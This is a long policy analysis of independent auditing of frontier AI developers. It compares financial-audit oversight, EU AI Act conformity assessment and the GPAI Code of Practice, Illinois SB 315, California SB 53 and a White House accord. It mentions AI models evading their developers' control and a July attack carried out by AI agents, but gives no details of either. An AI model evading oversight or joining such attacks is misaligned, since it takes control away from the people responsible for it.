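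Inspectors found that KPMG had gathered too little evidence in eight of the 64 audits they reviewed. They had picked 48 of the 64 for risk, 12 at random and four to study particular topics, and all eight failures were among those picked for risk. Twelve random audits are too few to show that deficiencies are rare. If 22% of all KPMG's audits were deficient, a random sample of 12 would still contain no deficient audits about one time in 20 (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). The inspectors' criticisms of a firm's quality controls also stay secret if the firm deals with them within 12 months.

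The Big Four's fall from 20% to 8% is too large to be luck, but people disagree about the cause. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), by the Center for Audit Quality, the profession's own association, also describes "meaningful progress". George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, suspects that the regulator has become more lenient. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he points out that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Audit firms can also privately challenge a draft report before it is published. Kramer concedes that he is speculating about what happened in private.

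Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that disciplinary cases fell from 51 to 37 in 2025, which fits Kramer's suspicion. But the Big Four's rate was only 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, so a low rate has occurred before. The PCAOB also cautions that it examines a different mix of audits each year. As with New York's DCWP, a small number of findings may mean that the firms did good work or that the regulator searched poorly.

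The PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, now wants inspections to focus on each firm's system for ensuring quality. In a speech quoted in CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections*, he argued that the audits inspectors select are a "non-statistical sample" that gives an incomplete view of that system. He is right about the sample, but a larger, random sample would also fix the problem. Inspecting the system first would bring the PCAOB closer to ISO/IEC 42001, under which a company can have good procedures and still produce bad results.

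### Other sources of money

AI assessors live mainly on donations and on payments from the developers they assess, although METR refuses the latter. Brundage and colleagues list five alternatives. They consider insurers and regulators especially promising, but recommend no single model because there is so little evidence on how well any of them works. They do not cost the options individually, but each has an evident price:

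| Who pays the auditor? | Why it might help | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate a risk | They care only about losses they cover |
| A pool run by a regulator | The developer has no control over the fee | The state needs expert staff, and politicians can interfere |
| Business customers in high-stakes fields | They want to know whether the product is safe | Each would prefer that another customer paid, and few care about models used only inside the developer |
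| A levy on the whole industry | The money is steady, and no single company controls it | An industry body might choose lenient auditors |
| A mixture of these | No payer has full control | It is complicated, and the payers may want different things |

An insurer whose policy pays out at most $500 million loses the same amount in a $1 billion accident as in a $100 billion one. It therefore has little financial reason to pay an auditor to tell the two apart, even though the public worries most about the largest accidents.

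A levy can be small. At 0.1% of revenue, a developer with $10 billion in sales would contribute $10 million a year. But a levy does not guarantee independence. The PCAOB is funded by a levy on public companies and brokers, and the SEC could still cut the PCAOB's budget. The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues want for AI would be vulnerable in the same way, since its standards would need the government's approval.

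Gujarat's statewide scheme suggests a simpler option, in which the developer pays a fixed fee and somebody else picks the auditor. (Illinois has its own payment rules for AI audits.)

### Measuring the same thing twice

Assigning auditors instead of letting companies choose them requires no measuring instrument, so this part of the Gujarat reform should be the easiest to copy. It would still need legal backing, because most AI developers take part voluntarily and could refuse an assessor they had not picked, whereas Gujarat's plants had to submit audits. There are also few assessors to choose from. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluations of frontier AI. The organisations that employ them specialise, for example Apollo Research in deception and SecureBio in biological risks, and assigning auditors by lottery achieves little when only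 one of them can do the work.

Back-checks are harder to transfer to AI. An engineer can measure smoke with a standard instrument and compare the reading with a legal limit. Some evidence about AI can be rechecked in a similar way. A second team could rerun a random fifth of an auditor's benchmark tests on the same model, or trace a sample of messages through the logs, as METR did at OpenAI. This works only if the developer keeps the exact model, harness and settings available, which OpenAI had not done with the main model behind the July attack. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification.

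Many of the most important claims about AI can't be checked against a physical measurement like the chimney reading. If one assessor concludes that a model could not help a novice make a weapon and another disagrees, the second opinion doesn't establish which of them is right. Paying assessors to agree with each other would be a poor substitute for paying them to be accurate, because an assessor who reported a danger that everyone else had missed would lose money.

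Waiting to see who was right would take too long. Imagine that one auditor puts the chance of a serious accident at 1% per company per year, and another at 5%. Each year in which a company has no accident favours the first auditor, but only by a factor of 0.99 / 0.95, or about 1.04. The number of accident-free years needed to favour the first auditor by 20 to 1 is

ln 20 / ln(0.99 / 0.95)

or about 73. With five companies, that would take almost 15 years, and the models would have changed many times by then.

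An oversight body could get a known answer sooner by planting a fault. It could have a developer hide a flaw in a test copy of a model, or remove some entries from a set of logs, and then pay auditors according to how much they found. Auditors who never found anything would soon stand out, as they did in Gujarat. But a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises in training, so a good record on these exercises would be better evidence of an auditor's diligence than of the safety of the next model it approves.

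## The European Union's outside assessors

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, gives outside assessors legal backing through two routes. One covers high-risk systems, such as AI for hiring or border control and AI inside medical devices. The other covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations falls into this category.

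### When a company may assess itself

Before selling a high-risk system, its provider (usually the developer) must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Sometimes the provider does this alone, which the Act calls internal control. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an assessor designated by a member state and usually a private testing or certification firm. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out who assesses what:

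| High-risk system | Who assesses it? | When do the rules start? |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, essential services, policing, migration, justice, critical infrastructure | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, such as face recognition | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | A notified body, if the product's own rules require one | 2 August 2028 |

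Hiring software that needs an outside audit in New York will therefore not need one in the EU. The Commission can extend compulsory outside assessment to the uses in the first row, but it must consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

The EU does better than New York on exemptions. New York employers that consider their software exempt don't have to file anything. In the EU, a provider may decide that its system is not high-risk even though its use is on the Act's list, but it must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Regulators will have a list of exemptions to check and can ask for the reasons.

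For biometric systems, the notified body examines the provider's quality management and technical documents. It can also demand further tests or run its own. TÜV Rheinland, the notified body for PIP's breast implants, never had the implants examined. The provider can usually choose any notified body, so a lenient one may attract more clients. If the police, immigration authorities or EU institutions will use the system, a public regulator does the assessment instead.

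A substantial change to a system requires a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial. The assessor therefore has to judge in advance how far the system may change.

### How a standard can replace an assessor

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that Europe's standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to the standard, a system that meets it gets a "presumption of conformity". This means authorities assume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they have evidence that it doesn't.

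These standards can turn a general duty, such as making a system accurate, into something an assessor can check. For biometrics, they also determine whether an outside assessor is required. A company that sells face recognition needs a notified body until a standard exists. After that, it can assess itself if it applies the standard in full. If it applies only part of the standard, it still needs a notified body, but the company is the first to judge whether it has applied all of it. As Europe completes its standards, outsiders may therefore examine fewer biometric systems.

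Regulated products are treated similarly. If a product's own rules let the manufacturer skip outside assessment by following harmonised standards, that option remains when the product contains high-risk AI. The manufacturer can use it only if it also applies standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover all the AI requirements.

### Late standards and new dates

The high-risk rules were originally due in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by 16 and 12 months respectively. Its main reasons were that the standards, the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment were late. The German technical association VDE includes prEN 18285, the standard for carrying out the assessments, among the forthcoming standards.

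To avoid a shortage of assessors, the Omnibus lets notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices also assess the AI in them, once authorities have checked certain points about the bodies. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. If many wait until the deadline, authorities will have only about six months to process the applications before the product rules start.

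Each designation will specify the kinds of AI a body may assess. The Omnibus has separate codes for systems that process text, images or sound, but a single code for all generative AI. A body that is good at testing image generators could get the same code as one that specialises in chatbots. Another code covers "emerging" technologies, including agents, for which good test methods are scarce.

Systems already on the market when the rules start are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. A single unit sold before then exempts later units of the same type and model. Companies therefore have a reason to release systems early, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

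### External evaluators for the most capable models

The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to evaluate them. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which independent experts drafted for the Commission, describes one way to do this. Signing it is voluntary and, unlike meeting a harmonised standard, does not create a presumption that a developer complies with the Act.

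*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta is not on the list, although it gave METR access to its internal models for the Frontier Risk Report. Companies that have not signed must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

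Signatories to the Code promise that independent external evaluators, as well as their own staff, will test a model as part of the full risk assessment before release. The Code allows two exceptions.

The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process or was on the market before the Code came out. The new model must not create materially different risks, and it must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, "within a negligible margin of error". Without that margin, a model identical to the old one would fail a comparison on ten benchmarks about 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.5¹⁰) by scoring higher on at least one of them, assuming that the scores vary independently and never tie. The Code also calls for a safety margin to allow for measurement errors, but doesn't give a figure for either margin.

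The second exception applies if the company looks early for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. The Code's example of a sufficient search is a public call open for 20 business days. Evaluators are scarce, so some searches may well fail. The company must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable, but it can still release the model.

An independent evaluator must not depend on the company financially or be under its control when reaching conclusions. The Code does not forbid payment, so an evaluator with many clients could probably charge a fee, but one that relied on a single developer's contracts for its income would not qualify. The company chooses the evaluator but must explain its choice to the EU's AI Office.

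Evaluators should receive, as far as the test requires:

- the model with the fewest safeguards, its reasoning, and in some cases its internal calculations
- the hidden instructions, relevant training data and earlier test results
- enough time, for which the Code suggests at least 20 business days in most cases
- enough computing power and engineering help to repeat runs and fix faults

The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without their permission. This protects secret test questions, such as FrontierMath's, better than a verbal promise would.

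### Protection after release

The Code also provides for outside research after a model's release. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories will give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version and to one with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who publish their findings, provided the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not misusing private data. A company can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days.

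Researchers have asked for this kind of safe harbour, but it covers only evaluators the company has selected. The company must publish its selection criteria, which would make it somewhat harder to exclude a qualified critic without a reason. The promise does not protect a researcher who tests a public chatbot without applying.

The AI Office sees much more of the results than the public does. It receives an unredacted report on each model, along with any available reports from the external evaluators, while companies promise to publish summaries only "as necessary". For each relevant test, companies must include at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs. If a fault in the test harness spoiled half of the answers, five examples would have a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of including at least one bad answer, but only a 23% chance if the fault spoiled 5% of them. The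 AI Office can ask for more examples, but it first needs a reason to suspect a problem.

The Code also ties outside testing mostly to a model's release. During development, companies can rely on lighter tests that don't have to meet the Code's full requirements. A company that uses a model only internally may therefore never have to let an outsider examine it. METR's Frontier Risk Report, by contrast, was about such internal models.

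### A taskforce to check the evaluators

The Code lists qualifications for evaluators but does not set up a body to accredit them. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, had proposed one while the Code was still at the drafting stage. A taskforce of independent experts, housed within the institutions that the AI Act creates, would write standards for evaluations, approve and review outside evaluators, and audit the tests of companies, evaluators and the AI Office itself. The standards would have four aims:

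- Internal validity: the result is true of the model under the conditions of the test. A harness that cuts off a model's answers fails this.
- External validity: the result is a good guide to what happens outside the test. Paskov and colleagues give the example of Meta, which tested whether Llama 3 refused harmful requests, although users can cheaply remove the safeguards of a model they have downloaded.
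- Reproducibility: someone else gets a consistent result with the same data, code and conditions.
- Portability: other institutions can easily run the test on their own software and hardware.

The Code requires the first three and defines them in similar terms, but leaves out portability. An evaluator may therefore have to use the developer's harness, and a fault in it could affect the evaluator's results. A portable test would also make it easier for a second team to repeat an evaluator's work, as the engineers in Gujarat repeated pollution readings.

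Paskov and colleagues warn that fixed standards can do harm. If a standard required every company to run a particular test, companies would have to keep reporting its scores even after the questions had leaked, and evaluators would have less time to develop better tests. They add that extra paperwork could discourage new evaluators from entering the field, and that having standards at all could create a false sense of security. They therefore want the taskforce to update its standards regularly, for example every 12 months. Even that may be slow for models that change every few weeks, and they acknowledge that bureaucracy could hinder the taskforce.

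The Code's signatories now have a "Signatory Taskforce", chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. It is a forum for the companies under assessment, so it can't serve as an independent body that approves evaluators.

### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

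The AI Office can ask developers for documents and information. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can also evaluate a model itself if that information is insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, which a warning from the Act's scientific panel could prompt it to do. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing and request access to the model through an API (a connection for sending requests to a model) or to its source code. A developer that refuses access risks a fine, whereas METR's investigators had to accept what OpenAI offered them.

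Detailed rules on access and the choice of experts took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The law firm CMS noted that a draft would also have let the Commission ask for model weights.

So far, the AI Office is publicly known to have questioned companies but not to have tested a model. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests on 24 August. In October, the Commission's Henna Virkkunen said the Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents after finding their voluntary disclosures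 insufficient. On 4 December, the Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that both companies were expected to face EU investigations.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act may be hard to apply partly because most of the OpenAI agents in the July attack ran on an internal research model, while many of the Act's duties concern models that companies put on the market.

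The Omnibus gives the AI Office further powers over most AI systems that a developer builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. The AI Office can inspect premises, order a company to explain a system or preserve data, and appoint outside auditors. A company that obstructs it could owe up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with $10 billion in annual sales, that is about $1.4 million a day, compared with New York's maximum of $1,500 a day for each violation.

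The Omnibus also changes who picks the assessor for some systems. If a high-risk system under the AI Office's supervision needs outside assessment, the Commission is responsible for it and assigns the work to a notified body. The Commission can withdraw the job if the body performs badly. As in Gujarat's current scheme, the company pays the assessor but can't choose a lenient one. The change will apply to few systems, because providers assess most listed uses themselves and the AI Office does not supervise most AI in regulated products.

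Legal powers are of little use without people who can run difficult tests. The Code's lead drafters wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and noted that the UK's AISI had recruited experts from frontier developers by paying much more than government usually does. Outside experts can fill some gaps, but the AI Office would hire from the same small pool as the developers.

### Yearly audits of large platforms

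The EU already requires outside audits under another law, the Digital Services Act. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor gives an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative".

Some of the duties are easy to audit, such as providing a contact point for users. Others are vague, such as the duty to assess the "systemic risks" of a service and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. Suppose a video platform introduces a filter to protect teenagers from content about self-harm. One auditor might give a positive opinion because the platform had studied the risk, chosen a recognised measure and documented it. Another might measure what teenagers see, find that the filter misses half of the harmful videos, and give a negative opinion. Both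 could defend their conclusions under the law, but the platform picks the auditor and has a reason to choose the first.

New York's law has the opposite problem, because its formula is precise but covers only part of what matters. The Code's duty to keep systemic risks "acceptable" is closer to the European platform rules. Each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so evaluators' favourable reports on two companies' models may not mean the same thing.

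When a very large platform contains an AI system, the Omnibus makes the platform's risk assessment, safety measures and audit the "first point of entry" for assessing that system. The AI Office can still investigate afterwards. But regulators need the company's consent to use information obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other, so the AI Office might have to collect the same evidence again.

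## Audit duties in the United States: Illinois, California and the White House accord

From 2028, a new Illinois law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), will require the largest frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The law has no exception like the one in the EU's Code, which lets a developer release a model without outside testing if it looks for an evaluator and finds none. California and New York already had laws on frontier AI, but neither requires a yearly audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

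Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. The bill had passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, said in a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats that the state should have safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs".

The federal government has relied on promises instead. In September, six companies signed an accord with President Trump, pledging to have outsiders check their safety controls. They have since agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, a year before the Illinois duty begins, but nobody can enforce the pledge.

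### Which developers Illinois covers

The audit duty applies to a "large frontier developer", as defined in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The company must have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The company and its affiliates must also have had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year.

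Operations used in later training count along with those from the original run, so a company can't avoid the Act by splitting the work into stages. If it uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁵ to fine-tune it, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the Act covers the model. But a company that learned to build an equally capable model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and had trained nothing larger, would not have to be audited. The revenue test similarly excludes a well-funded start-up with a powerful model and few customers.

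From January 2027, covered developers must file a yearly disclosure statement with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which will publish a list of those that have filed. New York City had no such list when it began to enforce its law on hiring software, so a missing audit there proved very little. The few companies that train models this large are well known, so a missing audit in Illinois should be easy to spot.

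### What the auditor has to judge

Each covered developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages "catastrophic risk". The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

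- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The framework must cover ten subjects, including the developer's danger thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the security of its unreleased models. It must also cover risks from models that the company uses only internally. The Illinois auditor has a wider task on this point, because the EU's Code ties outside testing mostly to a model's release.

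The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with these requirements, which include following its own framework. The Act requires an audit of the company's compliance, so an auditor might run a model to check something the company has claimed, but does not have to. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* describes "independent inspections of AI systems", and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) writes of audits of AI models, which can give the impression that the models themselves must be audited.

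One objection to the law is that auditors will have to judge compliance with safety rules when nobody has agreed on what makes a frontier model safe enough, but this is not a serious problem for part of the work. Suppose a company's framework contains the 70% limit on test Y and promises that senior managers will review any model that exceeds it. An auditor can look up the scores, the dates and the minutes of the review, and can check whether the company published each important change to the framework, with its reasons, within the 30 days the Act allows.

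The objection is much stronger when applied to the limit itself. A company that set the limit at 90% could pass the same audit, because the Act lets developers choose their own thresholds. A clean report would show that the company had kept its promises, but not whether those promises were good. The Act may even encourage weak promises, because a developer that breaks its own framework can be liable for a penalty. Its lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer wording like "we will consider appropriate safeguards", which is almost impossible to break.

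The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". AI auditors can borrow much from the detailed standards that financial auditors use to plan audits, gather evidence and report. But those standards will not help them decide how hard a tester should have tried to draw out a model's abilities, or how many failures are too many. A developer's framework must describe its approach to using national and international standards, so auditors could get firmer criteria as bodies such as NIST and ISO finish their work. Until then, the most informative part of the audit report may be the detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, where the auditor has some room to criticise a system that is weak but complies with the law.

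### Who may be the auditor

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The Act requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could probably meet this requirement by bringing in specialists, while a technical group such as METR might need to hire people who know how to audit a company. No public body approves auditors in advance, and nobody inspects their work afterwards the way the PCAOB inspects the work of financial auditors. The Act's civil penalties apply to developers, so a careless auditor risks its reputation but not a fine under the Act.

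Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. This rule clearly excludes an auditor that owns shares in the developer, but it is less clear whether it excludes one that earns large consulting fees from the developer, as Arthur Andersen did from Enron, because the Act does not define "financial interest". The word "independent" and the reference to auditing standards suggest that the rule should exclude such an auditor. The report must also disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it. New York City's law is more explicit and bars anyone who helped develop the software from auditing it.

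The developer may not make the auditor's payment, or its size, depend on the result. That rules out a bonus for a clean report, but it doesn't stop the developer from choosing a more lenient auditor the following year. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a client and expects to keep it for ten years. If the client leaves after a harsh first report, the auditor loses $18 million in future fees, even though no payment was tied to the result. The experiment in Gujarat suggests that auditors respond to this kind of pressure. Illinois could reduce it by assigning auditors, or by giving each one a fixed term that the developer can't cut short.

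A developer that skips an audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. A company with $10 billion in annual sales takes in $1 million about every 53 minutes. METR used about $400,000 of computing credits to study roughly one week of events at OpenAI, so a thorough yearly audit could plausibly cost more than the maximum penalty for skipping an audit the first time. The penalty alone is a weak deterrent for a large company, though such a company would have other reasons to comply, such as avoiding the embarrassment of a state lawsuit.

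### What the auditor sees and what everyone else sees

The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published under the Act. This is a stronger position than METR had at OpenAI, which decided what to hand over. But the Act mentions only materials, not interviews or the models themselves. If an auditor thinks a test needs to be rerun and the developer disagrees, the Act provides no quick way to settle the dispute.

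To protect its secrets, the developer can make the auditor work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. Some restrictions are reasonable, since an auditor's laptop would be an attractive target for thieves. But restrictions also make the audit harder to check, because the auditor may have been unable to keep copies of the evidence for a second auditor to review.

The auditor's report must include:

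- whether the developer has substantially complied, and any important deviations with the reasons for them
- recommendations for fixing those deviations
- the assessment of internal controls
- the names of the people involved, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages such conflicts
- the audit's methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature

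Readers would learn far more from the auditor's report than from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The developer must publish the report, along with a summary, within 30 days of receiving it. However, the Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports could appear late in 2028 or afterwards.

Before publication, the developer can remove what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. In METR's Frontier Risk Report, the assessor wrote the statement about redactions and could have warned readers if the redactions had distorted the conclusions. In Illinois, the developer writes this statement, and the Act gives the auditor no right to add a comment.

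A second objection to the law, which its text supports, is that the state has no explicit right to see the full report either. The developer sends the redacted version to the emergency agency and the Attorney General, and the Act also allows redactions if they ask for access to the report. Officials therefore have to judge whether a redaction was justified without seeing the redacted text.

Another clause exempts from public-records requests "any unredacted version" of an audit report that the agency or the Attorney General holds, along with the auditor's working papers. The legislators presumably expected the state to hold such documents in some cases. A developer might hand them over voluntarily, or the Attorney General might obtain them during a lawsuit. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it has a frontier model deployed, plus five years, so the evidence should still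 exist. But the Attorney General would first need a reason to sue, and that reason might be in the redacted text. The EU's AI Office does not have this problem with developers' own reports, because companies that follow the Code send it unredacted copies.

Illinois could fix this with a small amendment letting state officials read the full report on the company's premises, under the same restrictions as the auditor. The exemption from public-records requests already protects anything they took away. Officials would also need to understand the report. New York City assigned enforcement of its hiring law to a consumer agency that admitted it was not an expert in AI, and an agency that deals with emergencies and homeland security may have similar trouble.

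The state will have other sources of information. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must also send the agency summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The Act also protects employees who work on critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General. These employees may be the best check on the auditors, since they would know if a clean report had left out something important.

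### California's disclosure law

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, relies on disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the reasoning behind it. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, and lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act too early or leave the public exposed if they wait. California therefore trusts frontier developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and it gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. The law is supposed to produce evidence that lawmakers can use to write later rules.

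Two of the many contributors to the study behind *Trust but Verify* have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, but the study still concludes that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". Without a regular audit, verification depends on officials noticing a problem. If a company published its 70% limit on test Y and quietly ignored it, California officials might learn of it from an incident report or a whistleblower, while Illinois would require someone to check every year.

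DLA Piper finds the laws of California, New York and Illinois very similar apart from the audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that together they amount to a national standard in practice, since developers will operate their models in all three states. Levi and colleagues see an "emerging patchwork" of state laws, a common complaint from industry. For audits, the patchwork is less of a burden than the term suggests, because a developer is unlikely to write a separate safety framework for each state. An auditor hired to satisfy Illinois will therefore mostly examine the same document that readers in California and New York rely on. The company pays for one audit, and people in the other states can read the published report.

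### Registering or licensing the auditors

Illinois lets the developer decide whether an auditor is competent, at least until the Attorney General objects. Two Californian measures address who may audit. Under the 2025 version of AB 1405, AI auditors would enrol on a state agency's register, and the public could report auditors' misconduct to the agency. SB 813 concerns standards for "independent verification organisations", private bodies that check AI systems with the state's approval. An early 2025 version would have had the Attorney General designate these bodies, and would have given developers whose systems they certified some protection in lawsuits over harm. Virginia's HB 797 instead asks lawmakers to study the subject.

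A register of auditors costs little and gives people a place to send complaints. Such a place is useful because New York's Comptroller found that most test complaints about hiring software never reached the agency responsible. But enrolling doesn't prove that an auditor is any good, and customers could mistake a place on an official list for approval.

A licence offers more assurance if the state tests applicants properly and can withdraw it. Protection in court would also give developers a reason to seek an assessment voluntarily. But it would make a bad assessment more harmful, since a person injured by an AI system might lose a lawsuit because of a carelessly issued certificate.

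Licensing also does not settle who chooses the auditor. Suppose the state licenses five firms, and that the chances of their reporting a particular serious weakness are 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 30%. If the state assigned one at random, the chance that the weakness came out would be

(90% + 80% + 70% + 60% + 30%) / 5 = 66%

A developer that knew the firms' reputations and was free to choose among them could pick the last one and reduce the chance to 30%. The state would have to recheck some of the firms' work to discover that one of them rarely finds anything.

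### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI.) Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the EU's Code, did not sign the accord.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

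1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent it from breaking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

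The accord requires more of an auditor than Illinois does in one respect, because the auditor must report whether a company's controls work. If a company installed monitoring software exactly as its framework promised, but the software missed half of the dangerous behaviour, an Illinois auditor could still find that the company had complied, although a good one would criticise the software in the assessment of internal controls. An auditor under the accord would have to report that the software was ineffective.

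In most other respects, the accord is weaker:

| | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Is it binding? | Yes, with penalties of up to $3 million per violation | No |
| When does it start? | 1 January 2028 | Companies agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| How often is there an audit? | Every year | Not specified |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | The developer |
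| Who is qualified? | A firm with demonstrated competence, including experience of using technical experts | Not defined |
| What does independence require? | No financial interest on either side, and no payment tied to the result | Not defined |
| Who receives the report? | The public and the state, with redactions | The board committee |

The original accord had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, and the White House published them on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. There is no deadline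 for the auditors to finish their work.

The order of these deadlines creates a problem, because each company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs to have the standards that the auditor will presumably use. An auditor who starts early can plan the work and point out gaps, but may also be drawn into helping to write the standards, which the accord does not prohibit. Desai of Schellman warns that readers should doubt the objectivity of a firm that helped design the controls it reviews.

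It is also unclear who the auditors will be. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other assessors in November, before the deadlines existed. It might count one of them as its external auditor, or it could hire an accounting firm. Either choice would fulfil the pledge, but the reports would probably be very different. Desai says the accord in general would let two developers meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour.

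### Arguments over the accord

Supporters present the accord as a beginning. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told reporters that "this isn't the only thing we will ever do" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The accord applied to six companies at once, while Illinois's audit requirement is more than a year away. A voluntary scheme can also adapt quickly, which matters because nobody yet knows how best to audit a frontier developer.

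President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". He also said the models were so complex that it was very hard for an outsider to examine them. That is an odd argument for an accord that calls for outsiders to do something similar. The models' complexity is a better argument for strict requirements on auditors' skills.

Assessment firms have objected to the lack of such requirements. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor argues that a credible market would protect the public and stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. The argument is partly self-interested, as is Desai's, but the economics are sound. Suppose a careful audit costs $3 million and a superficial one $300,000. If both fulfil the pledge and outsiders can't tell them apart, a developer that pays for the careful one spends an extra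 $2.7 million and gets no credit. Careful firms would then have to lower their standards or lose the business. Desai also wants requirements to match the risk, because smaller developers could not afford an audit designed for the largest companies.

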